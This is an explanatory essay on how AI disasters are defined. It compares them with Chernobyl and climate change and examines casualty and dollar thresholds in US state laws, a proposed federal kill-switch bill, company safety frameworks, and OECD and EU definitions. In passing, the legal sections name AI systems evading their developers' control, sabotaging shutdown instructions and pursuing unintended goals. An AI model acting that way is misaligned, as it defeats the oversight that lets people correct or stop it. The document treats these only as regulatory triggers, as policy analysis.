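# What would count as an AI disaster, and how far climate change and Chernobyl are useful comparisons

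## The basic terms, and the two disasters used for comparison

An AI disaster, in the loosest sense, is very serious harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or helps to cause. Lawmakers, companies and researchers have tried to define how serious the harm has to be, but they have not agreed. Many people therefore explain what they mean by comparing it to a disaster unrelated to AI. Two common comparisons are climate change and the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in the Soviet Union.

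Comparing AI risk to Chernobyl or climate change can mean different things. Someone who warns of an "AI Chernobyl" may expect a sudden accident that kills a great many people, or one that kills few but turns the public against a whole industry. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, uses Chernobyl to illustrate the possible death toll, and argues that the worst failures of advanced AI, like those of nuclear power, could kill thousands of people within months. Someone who says that AI risk deserves as much attention as climate change may mean that the harm would reach every country, or only that governments should spend more on preventing it. Judging these claims requires some basic terms and a fairly detailed account of what happened at Chernobyl and how climate change does its damage.

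### Terms for harm and risk

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance involving an AI system that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. An AI incident is one or more events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. If a hospital's software recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse notices in time, the near miss is a hazard, but it becomes an incident if the patient takes the dose and falls ill. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI disaster as an incident serious enough to disrupt a community or society and perhaps exceed its capacity to cope.

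"Catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population (about 800 million people today) but leaves recovery possible. Laws and companies often set the bar far lower, so the word is unclear without a number. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A disaster of any size is existential only if humanity cannot recover from it, so the paper classes the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, as catastrophic but not existential.

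All these words describe how bad an outcome is. Risk combines that severity with the probability of the outcome. Suppose one kind of accident has a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing 10 people, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000. Multiplying probability by deaths gives one expected death a year for both, but few governments would treat them alike. The small accident happens often enough for people to learn from it. The large one could overwhelm a region's hospitals the first time it happened, and nobody will have seen enough cases to check whether "1 in 10,000" was right. Calling something a possible AI Chernobyl describes its severity, so its probability still has to be estimated.

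### The accident

On 25 April 1986, the crew of Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in what is now northern Ukraine, began preparing for a test ahead of a routine shutdown. A reactor needs electric pumps to keep cooling water moving through it. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, the crew wanted to learn how long the slowing turbines could keep powering those pumps after a power cut. An attempt the year before had failed because the power ran down too quickly.

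The main source for the next hours is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) corrected its own first report. At 14:00 the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked the plant to postpone the shutdown. The reactor ran at about half power for another nine hours, with its emergency cooling system disconnected. Shortly after midnight, as the crew resumed the shutdown, the power dropped to 30 megawatts of heat, far below the 700 the test required, and they could raise it only to 200. By then xenon, a by-product that slows the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons, had built up in the core, and the operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods to compensate. They started the test at 01:23:04. Thirty-six seconds later the emergency shutdown began. Within three seconds alarms registered a runaway rise in power, and six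 seconds after that the instruments signalled a burst fuel channel. Steam explosions destroyed the reactor, and radioactive material escaped into the air for about ten days.

A shutdown could make matters worse because of faults in the reactor's design. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, steam bubbles in the cooling water could speed up the chain reaction, so a rise in power produced more steam, which raised the power further. The second fault was in the control rods, which each carried a section of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs neutrons far better than graphite does, so the reaction there briefly grew stronger. Engineers had found this effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, and the chief designer promised changes but never made them. The IAEA group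 thinks the descending rods were probably the decisive factor, but concedes that nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

The operators broke fewer rules than Soviet experts claimed at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986. The advisory group found the Soviet account plausible at the time, but by 1992 it had learned that several of the supposed violations broke no rule: nothing forbade running the reactor at low power, and the chief engineer had authorised the disconnection of the emergency cooling. Other charges stood. The crew let the reserve of control rods in the core fall to the equivalent of about 8, when the minimum was 15, and they changed the test on the spot when they could not raise the power. There were mitigating circumstances even for the violation over the rods. The computer that calculated the reserve was some 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes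 for each calculation, and the operators did not know that the limit protected them against a power surge. The regulator responsible for both designers and operators was too weak to resist the pressure for production.

So the accident can illustrate bad engineering, reckless operation or failed oversight, depending on which part of the story a speaker picks. It can also illustrate secrecy, because the Soviet government delayed the public announcement and then released only selective information, according to the Chernobyl Forum's *Chernobyl's Legacy* (2005), the joint assessment of eight UN bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. The authorities did evacuate the roughly 50,000 residents of Pripyat, the nearest city, within 40 hours, and iodine tablets there reduced thyroid doses by a factor of about six. Elsewhere, children drank milk from cows that had eaten contaminated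 grass, and many of these children later developed thyroid cancer.

### What it cost, and how many it killed

Chernobyl caused few early deaths for such a famous accident. *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011), by the UN's scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), reports that two workers died in the immediate aftermath and 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a very high dose. The syndrome killed 28 of them. For comparison, Ortega cites a 1975 report for the American nuclear regulator, which estimated that the worst conceivable reactor accident would cause 3,000 early deaths and up to 60,000 later deaths from cancer.

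Chernobyl counts as a disaster much more because of the disruption it caused. The authorities moved 116,000 people out in the spring and summer of 1986 and another 220,000 in later years. They also took 784,320 hectares of farmland out of use. Government estimates from the 1990s put the total cost over two decades at hundreds of billions of dollars, a very rough figure given Soviet prices and the unstable exchange rates that followed. In 1991 Belarus spent 22.3 per cent of its national budget on the consequences. The Chernobyl Forum considers the effect on mental health the largest public health problem that the accident caused. It also notes that people who stayed in their villages, or went back against the rules, have coped better psychologically than those whom the state resettled, so the response itself caused some of the harm.

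Later deaths are harder to count. By 2005 doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people who were children or adolescents in 1986, and 15 of these patients had died. UNSCEAR attributes a substantial fraction of the cases to contaminated milk. It finds no persuasive evidence of any other radiation effect on the health of the general population. It is also uncertain how many emergency workers died from radiation. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), the World Health Organization's press release on the Chernobyl Forum's findings, gives "fewer than 50" deaths directly attributed to radiation by mid-2005, some of them as late as 2004. But 19 survivors of radiation syndrome died after 1986, and both UNSCEAR and the Forum doubt that radiation killed most of them.

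The best-known figure for Chernobyl's eventual death toll is 4,000. Nuclear Engineering International's *Consequences for health* breaks it down into 47 emergency workers, 9 children with thyroid cancer and 3,940 people who could die of cancer in the future, so almost all of it is a projection. The figure covers the roughly 600,000 people with the highest exposure, among whom the Chernobyl Forum expects about 100,000 fatal cancers from other causes. An increase of up to four per cent in those deaths would be very difficult to detect against the normal variation in cancer rates, and no test can tell whether radiation caused a particular cancer.

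Since nobody can observe these deaths, researchers calculate them. They know the effect of high doses fairly well, chiefly from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. What a small extra dose does is an assumption. The one that the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* adopts for most cancers is the linear no-threshold model, on which risk rises in proportion to dose from zero upwards. It follows that

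expected extra deaths = risk of death per unit of dose × number of people × average dose.

For example, the Chernobyl Forum estimates that the 5 million people who lived in the less contaminated areas received an average dose of 10 to 20 millisieverts over two decades. Natural background radiation gives a person about 2.4 millisieverts a year. If we assume a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer per 1,000 millisieverts, a round figure close to those used in radiation protection, the formula gives between 2,500 and 5,000 deaths, although individual risk rises on average by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. If doses this small do no harm, there were no such deaths. Including the rest of Europe, where hundreds of millions of people received even smaller doses, would raise the formula's total.

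Much of the dispute over the toll is about this formula and the population an author applies it to. Union of Concerned Scientists staff apply it to UNSCEAR's dose estimates, which include the rest of Europe. UNSCEAR accepts the linear model as a cautious rule for protecting people, but declines to make the same calculation because of "unacceptable uncertainties in the predictions". Laka (2011), a group critical of nuclear power, objects that the real prediction in the IAEA and WHO reports is more than 9,000 deaths. The 4,000 figure excludes the 5 million people in the less contaminated areas, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to.

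The highest estimate, up to 900,000 deaths, comes from a 2009 publication that Laka also cites and that drew on Russian and Ukrainian reports. The Chernobyl Forum had already called claims of tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths highly exaggerated. It gave a strong reason. Adult mortality was rising across the former Soviet Union, in both clean and contaminated regions, and local people tended to blame radiation for deaths from heart disease, injuries and poisonings. Any total based on records from those years has to subtract that rise first. The evidence supports little beyond a few dozen deaths that doctors could observe, plus several thousand more if the linear model holds at low doses.

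### How climate change does harm

Climate change has built up gradually, with no starting point comparable to Chernobyl's. Carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and warms the planet for centuries, so a tonne has the same effect whichever country or source it comes from. The warming depends on total emissions since industrialisation, to which every country has contributed, in very unequal shares. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, reported in 2023 that the world was about 1.1 °C warmer in 2011–2020 than in 1850–1900.

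The heatwaves, floods, failed harvests and malaria through which this warming kills people also kill people without it, so researchers estimate its contribution by comparison. For a single heatwave, they run climate models with and without the added greenhouse gases to see how much more often such heat occurs. In 2014, the World Health Organization compared a warming future with one in which the climate stayed as it was, and projected about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from heat, malaria, diarrhoea and childhood undernutrition. The figure covers only those causes and depends on guesses about how rich and healthy poor countries will be by then.

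The two disasters also differ in what is uncertain. Before 1986, the uncertainty was whether an RBMK reactor would ever explode. Climate change is already causing some harm, and the uncertainty is about how much more it will cause and who will suffer it.

Chernobyl was an acute accident that began at a known moment, in one place, at a plant with an identifiable owner. Investigators could reconstruct it from instrument records, and the state could evacuate people from the area. Climate change is a gradual, worldwide process. The people who cause the harm overlap with those who suffer it, and closing any one source of emissions makes almost no difference overall. The contrast is weakest for Chernobyl's projected cancer deaths, the most disputed part of its toll. These deaths are scattered over decades among millions of people and can only be estimated with a formula. They resemble deaths from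 a warming climate more than they resemble those of the 28 workers who died of radiation sickness in 1986.

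## Defining a disaster by deaths and dollars

A government that wants companies to prepare for an AI disaster has to specify which outcomes it means. One way is to set a harm threshold, a number above which harm counts as severe or catastrophic. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have set theirs at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Some AI companies have set much higher thresholds in their own safety policies.

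### The case for a number

A law that imposes a duty has to specify when the duty applies. If a law required companies to plan for "very serious" harm, a company could argue that almost any scenario fell short, and a regulator could treat an embarrassing accident with two injuries as a catastrophe. Both would find it harder to dispute whether an accident had killed more than 50 people. Journalists, insurers and courts can also count deaths for themselves, whatever they think about AI.

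California's legislators had similar aims for SB 53, their 2025 law on the most capable AI models (full text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53*, 2025). In the law's opening findings, they note that the major developers already publish safety policies voluntarily, but that not all of them report consistently enough to protect the public. They therefore call for compulsory, standardised and objective reporting.

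In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make a related case for companies setting risk limits in advance. A company that decides how much risk is acceptable only after it has built and tested a model has a strong incentive to decide that the model is safe enough. Fixing a limit beforehand makes this motivated reasoning harder and makes the company more likely to act on its risk estimates.

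Koessler and colleagues would set limits that combine the severity of an outcome with its probability, as limits in older industries do. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Their template for AI is that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Most AI harm thresholds give a value for X but not for Y.

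### What the laws and the companies count

SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in force. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will "materially contribute" to harm above the threshold. A frontier model here is a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

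- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislators excluded risks that come from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, or from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property, so a stock market crash could wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars without reaching the threshold. Disruption to a community, which is central to the OECD's definition of a disaster, counts only if it injures people or damages property.

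SB 53 sets the level of harm, the X in Koessler and colleagues' template, at 50 casualties or $1 billion. For the probability, Y, it has only the word "material", which the law does not define. Suppose two developers each estimate that a new model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 60 people. One could treat this as a catastrophic risk and the other could dismiss it as immaterial, and the 50-casualty threshold would not help settle who was right.

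The threshold in SB 53 mainly determines what companies have to plan for. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. The threshold matters less for reporting. Developers must tell the state within 15 days about any "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, but also any loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, so a single injured person can be enough. The law sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish, to report truthfully or to follow the company's own framework, but no penalty for the deaths themselves.

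The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same numbers, causes and single-incident rule, but also excludes losses in share value. Developers there will have 72 hours to report an incident. The amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth, or $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) had the same definition when it passed its first chamber. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the enacted version as "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

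The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, sets a much lower threshold. A Democrat and a Republican introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them, suspend them or shut them down, and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order such a step. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the secretary could act if unintended conduct by an AI system caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

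Other triggers in the bill require no deaths, such as an AI system that sabotages an instruction to shut down or pursues a goal its developer never intended. These could allow the government to act before anyone is hurt, but they also leave much more to the secretary's judgement. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it is still dangerously unclear when a shutdown would be justified. That objection is weaker against the trigger of 10 deaths than against the one about unintended goals.

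The companies began with much larger disasters. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes the definition, which also required that an AI model had "directly caused" the devastation and that it would not have happened without the model. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, and version 3, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026, so the 2023 wording is out of date. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to severe harm without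 giving a number, and instead describes what a model would have to be able to do before the risk became serious.

| Text | People | Money | Single-event rule | Causes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1bn in property damage or loss, excluding share values | Yes | Help with weapons of mass destruction; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control |
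| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Yes | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | More than $1bn in property damage or loss | Yes | Virtually the same as California |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | At least 10 deaths | At least $100m in economic damage | Requires a "covered incident" | Unintended conduct by an AI system; other triggers need no deaths |
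| Anthropic, first policy (2023, since replaced) | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Misuse or autonomous behaviour, if the model is the direct cause |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No | Mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | No number | No number | No | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |

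Companies and states use these numbers for different purposes. Under state law, a company must plan for a risk above the threshold and publish what it is doing about it. OpenAI's definition describes the kind of disaster its framework is meant to prevent, but the company chooses safeguards based on tests of what a model can do. A high number is therefore weaker evidence of complacency in a company's policy than in a law.

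### An invented attack

Suppose a man with no training in chemistry gets detailed help from a frontier model, makes a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station. Sixty people die, and the contamination ruins property worth $400 million.

The attack is above the threshold in all three states. Its 60 deaths exceed the threshold of 50, and although the $400 million in damage is well short of $1 billion, passing either threshold is enough. The deaths arise from a single incident, and the model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon. The developer's one good defence would be that the man could have found much the same instructions in a public source other than an AI model, in which case the exclusion for public information might apply.

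Under OpenAI's definition, or Anthropic's from 2023, the same attack would have fallen well short of a catastrophe. The deaths are far fewer than "thousands", and the damage is 0.2 per cent of $200 billion, the smallest sum that "hundreds of billions" could naturally mean. Google DeepMind's framework gives no figure for comparison. The attack exceeds both figures in the Kill Switch Act, but the bill's casualty trigger concerns unintended conduct, so it might not apply to a model that did what its user asked, even if the developer had tried to train the model to refuse.

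Small changes to the story would change the result under the state laws. If the man had used the model to design a conventional bomb, the 60 deaths would count only if the model had acted without meaningful human oversight or had evaded someone's control, because conventional explosives are not on the list of weapons. If a hospital's AI system had caused the 60 deaths by giving doctors bad advice, none of the listed causes would obviously apply.

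Suppose the man attacks two stations a month apart and kills 30 people in each. Neither attack reaches the threshold by itself. Whether they count together depends on what "a single incident" means, which the laws do not define. The wording ties the incident to what the model did, so a state attorney general could argue that one episode of assistance led to all 60 deaths. The developer would reply that two attacks on different days are two incidents.

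The single-incident rule matters most for harm that builds up in small amounts. If AI systems ran thousands of separate frauds that took $1,000 each from 2 million people, the loss would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. Supporters of the rule can argue that harm from one incident is easier to attribute to AI. After one attack, investigators can recover the conversation with the model and ask experts how much it helped. With millions of small losses, they would have to estimate how much AI added to existing crime, as researchers do for deaths from climate change. Each fraud is also already a crime under laws that do not depend on a threshold. This defence is reasonable for a law about sudden disasters, but a general definition of severe AI harm that used the rule would exclude accumulating harm, however large the total became.

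It is also unclear how SB 53 treats attacks that nearly succeed. The nerve agent might be potent enough to kill 600 people but kill only 12 because a ventilation system disperses it. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by what could foreseeably happen, and requires a report when harm results from that risk. On one reading, a report is required because a model that could foreseeably contribute to hundreds of deaths did contribute to some. On another, no report is required because the risk was one of more than 50 casualties, and that did not happen.

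### What the thresholds imply about the value of a life

Each text with two numbers treats a certain amount of damage as serious enough to stand beside a certain number of casualties. Dividing one by the other gives an implied exchange rate:

implied value per person = money threshold ÷ people threshold.

Dividing the dollar threshold by the number of people gives $20 million per person for the state laws ($1 billion divided by 50) and $10 million per person for the Kill Switch Act ($100 million divided by 10).

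These figures can be compared with the value of a statistical life, the official figure American agencies use to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation set it at $13.2 million for 2023. It is based on what people will give up to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to lower their chance of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death.

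| Threshold | Calculation | Implied value per person | Multiple of $13.2m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | $100m ÷ 10 | $10m | 0.8 |
| State laws | $1bn ÷ 50 | $20m | 1.5 |
| OpenAI, and Anthropic in 2023 | $100bn ÷ 1,000 | $100m | 7.6 |

The companies' row is only a rough guide, because "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" are orders of magnitude. Depending on the numbers one picks for each, the implied value could be anywhere from about $20 million to $500 million.

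At the official value per death, SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths is equivalent to $660 million, and its $1 billion threshold to about 76 deaths. The mismatch is larger for serious injuries. The Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as serious at about a tenth of a death, so 50 such injuries come to about $70 million, one-fourteenth of the property damage that SB 53 treats as equivalent.

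The history of SB 53 is better evidence that nobody derived the two numbers from one scale. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people and $1 billion. A later Assembly analysis gives the first number as more than 50, and the enacted law kept $1 billion for damage. Halving the number of casualties without changing the sum doubled the implied value of a life from $10 million to $20 million. In the Illinois General Assembly, a bill called the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* combined 100 or more casualties with at least $1 billion, and another bill used more than 100 people with the same sum. The number of people varied while the sum stayed at $1 billion, a figure round enough to suggest that nobody calculated it.

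The death and dollar thresholds do not have to be equivalent, mainly because one can cover lethal attacks and the other can cover cyberattacks that ruin businesses without killing anyone. Also, agencies designed the value of a statistical life for small risks spread over many people, and a legislature may reasonably consider 50 deaths in one attack worse than 50 scattered ones. That could justify $20 million per death instead of $13.2 million, but it would not explain why the Kill Switch Act implies a value below the official one.

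The mismatch matters more when an event does both kinds of harm. An attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both state thresholds, even though its total cost would be about $1.5 billion at the official value of a life. An attack that killed 51 people and damaged no property would count as catastrophic, at a total cost of about $670 million. A law could avoid this by converting deaths into dollars and adding them to the damage. But it would then have to put an explicit price on a life, which is probably one reason legislators prefer two separate numbers.

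### Where the numbers come from

Kasirzadeh raised the main objection to numbers of this kind in a 2024 paper that assessed the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measuring instrument. Kasirzadeh found no clear and rigorous justification for choosing thousands of deaths rather than 100,000, or hundreds of billions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions, and argued that without published reasons, companies could choose numbers that suited them. A developer that wanted lighter safeguards could argue for a higher death threshold, so that its own model fell into a lower class of risk. Kasirzadeh proposed that international working groups of AI researchers, ethicists, economists and policymakers work out a justification, including how to value lives in different regions and how often to revise the thresholds.

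The gap between companies and states is consistent with this worry. OpenAI's figure for deaths is at least 40 times California's, and its dollar figure is at least 200 times as high. But the gap does not show that anyone manipulated a number. The texts have different purposes, and a company could pick thousands of deaths to concentrate on the very worst outcomes. It is hard to dispute the weaker claim that a reader cannot tell a principled choice from a convenient one when the author gives no reasons.

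The state laws partly address another of Kasirzadeh's objections. Anthropic's 2023 definition covered only harm that a model caused directly, which left out cases where AI was one important cause among several. Under SB 53, the developer's activity only has to contribute "materially" to the harm. However, the single-incident rule excludes the cumulative harms that Kasirzadeh also wanted companies to consider.

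The states also haven't made it easy to correct a badly chosen number. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to reconsider several definitions every year, including those of a frontier model and a large developer, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The law also doesn't adjust the $1 billion figure for inflation, so it will represent less and less real damage. New York's regulator can recommend changes to any part of the state's law in annual reports that begin in 2028.

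*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a more systematic review, graded the published frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54 per cent.

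Several of the criteria concerned risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining their risk tolerance. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues point out that if a company doesn't state its tolerance, outsiders can infer how much risk it accepts only from the safeguards it chooses, and they cannot easily see when it has lowered its standards.

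The reviewers judged documents, which may not match what a company does, and they checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good. One reviewer, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the standard they graded against. The reviewers accept that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. The grades also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Still, the result on risk tolerance depends less on judgement than the overall grades do, because a reader can check fairly easily whether a framework contains a probability.

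Vague frameworks also weaken the laws. SB 53 lets each large developer define the thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and fines developers that break their own frameworks. If a framework commits the company to act only "as appropriate", the attorney general will find it hard to prove a breach. Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. Applying the precise number in the statute then depends on a series of judgements that the company makes in its own words.

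### Whether an arbitrary line can still be useful

Someone who favours thresholds can concede that the numbers are arbitrary and still defend them, as they might defend speed limits. No theory shows that 50 kilometres an hour is the correct limit for a town, and a car at 51 is hardly more dangerous than one at 49. The limit works because drivers know it in advance, police can check it and nobody has to argue in court about what "too fast" means. A legislature that waited for a perfect justification would never set a limit. Similarly, a threshold of 50 deaths may be no better than one of 40 or 70, but any of them gives companies a fixed point to plan around.

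This is a good reply to the complaint that no one can justify the exact number. It works best for duties that begin after harm has occurred, such as the duty to report an incident, because by then the dead and injured are usually countable. (Even that is not always so: most of the deaths that researchers attribute to Chernobyl are estimates, and the state laws do not specify whether estimated deaths count.)

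The comparison is weaker for duties that apply before any harm occurs. A police officer can measure a car's speed, but a developer has to forecast how many deaths a new model will cause. Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on estimated risk can create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then base most decisions on whether a model has those capabilities, which testers can measure more reliably. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

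Traffic authorities can also learn from thousands of crashes a year whether a speed limit is too high. AI regulators have no comparable record of disasters, so a badly chosen threshold could stay in place for years without anyone noticing. That is a reason to review the threshold regularly, which California's law does not require.

The speed-limit argument also justifies only small differences between thresholds. Choosing 50 deaths over 70 needs little explanation. But many of the deadliest terrorist attacks and industrial accidents on record killed more than 50 people and fewer than several thousand. Anyone choosing between those two thresholds should explain why, because the choice decides whether events of that size count as disasters.

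## Defining a disaster by what a society can cope with

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction defines a disaster as a serious disruption of the way a community or society functions, which happens when a hazard reaches people who are exposed to it, vulnerable to it and poorly equipped to deal with it. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies also requires the disruption to exceed what the community can cope with from its own resources. Neither organization defines a disaster by a number of deaths, so a terrible accident that kills 40 people could be a disaster in one place but not in another.

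### The OECD's ladder

The OECD paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) applied this idea to AI and proposed three levels of actual harm. The lowest is the AI incident, which covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The harm can be modest, and training a model on copyrighted work may qualify before anyone has used the model. A serious AI incident requires a death or comparably serious harm. An AI disaster is a serious incident that also disrupts a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources".

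Perset and Aranda call these definitions drafts, although the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a post that introduced them, says experts and officials had deliberated over them for more than 18 months. Read literally, the top-level definition requires an AI disaster to disrupt a community but not to overwhelm it, because it says only that the disruption "may" exceed the community's capacity. Perset and Aranda took this wording from the UN, which mentions capacity only in a note. The Red Cross requires that the disruption exceed a community's capacity.

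They also chose the phrase "event, circumstance or series of events" so that small incidents could add up to a serious one. Thousands of small AI frauds, which California's single-incident rule would exclude, could therefore count together as a serious AI incident. The frauds would be a disaster only if they also disrupted a community, for instance by leaving people unable to trust ordinary bank transfers.

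### The same outage in two places

Suppose an AI system balances the electricity supply in a poor town and a rich city, and the same fault cuts off 40,000 people in each for three days. In the city, the hospital runs on generators, the water company has backup pumps, and shops in the next district stay open. The town's only clinic has fuel for eight hours. Its water pumps stop, families cannot afford to replace a week's spoiled food, and the mayor has to ask the regional government for water tankers and a field hospital. Because the town cannot cope without outside help, the outage is a disaster there but only an inconvenience in the city.

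(The town's outage would first have to qualify as a serious incident. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is irreversible, and the power came back. The outage would qualify if patients died in the clinic, or because it seriously harmed the community.)

This definition is useful to people who organise relief because it identifies who needs outside help. A threshold of 50 deaths would miss a village of 3,000 that lost 30 people, although that is 1% of its population, equivalent to 30,000 deaths in a city of 3 million. The definition also draws attention to things a government can change before anything goes wrong, such as a clinic's fuel supply. It also includes burdens that a death toll leaves out, such as the cost of Chernobyl to Belarus, which a larger and richer country could have met much more easily.

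For people who regulate developers, the same feature is a flaw. It makes the severity of a developer's mistake depend on how rich the victims are, which the developer cannot control and may not know. A company that sold only to rich cities could do billions of dollars of damage without causing a disaster under this definition. Perset and Aranda also let each jurisdiction decide what counts as serious, so two governments could classify the same event differently, and a government embarrassed by its response could insist that it had coped.

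People in the same city differ in how well they can cope with an accident. The Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) points out in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that an accident that shuts a public hospital matters less to people who can pay for a private one. Perset and Aranda can partly account for this, because their idea of a community includes people who share a characteristic as well as people who share a place. A city's poorest patients could therefore count as a community. But if an investigator may choose any group, almost every serious incident will be more than some group can cope with. The test still works well for deciding where to send help, but it is much less suited to deciding whom to punish.

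### Serious incidents and systemic risk in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also defines a "serious incident". Perset and Aranda aligned their definition with a late draft of the Act, so the two are very similar.

| Kind of harm | OECD: serious AI incident | EU AI Act: serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| People | A death, or serious harm to health | Same |
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Same |
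| Rights | Serious violations of human rights, or serious breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Any breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights |
| Property and surroundings | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

The Act has no category for disasters above "serious incident", which it uses to decide who must report what. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, will have to notify national authorities promptly of serious incidents, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. One death is enough to require a report. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) says the duty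 is meant to detect risks early, so a low bar makes sense.

"Systemic risk" in the Act concerns harm that has not happened yet. The term covers only risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum death toll or financial loss for that impact. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the products other companies build on the models.

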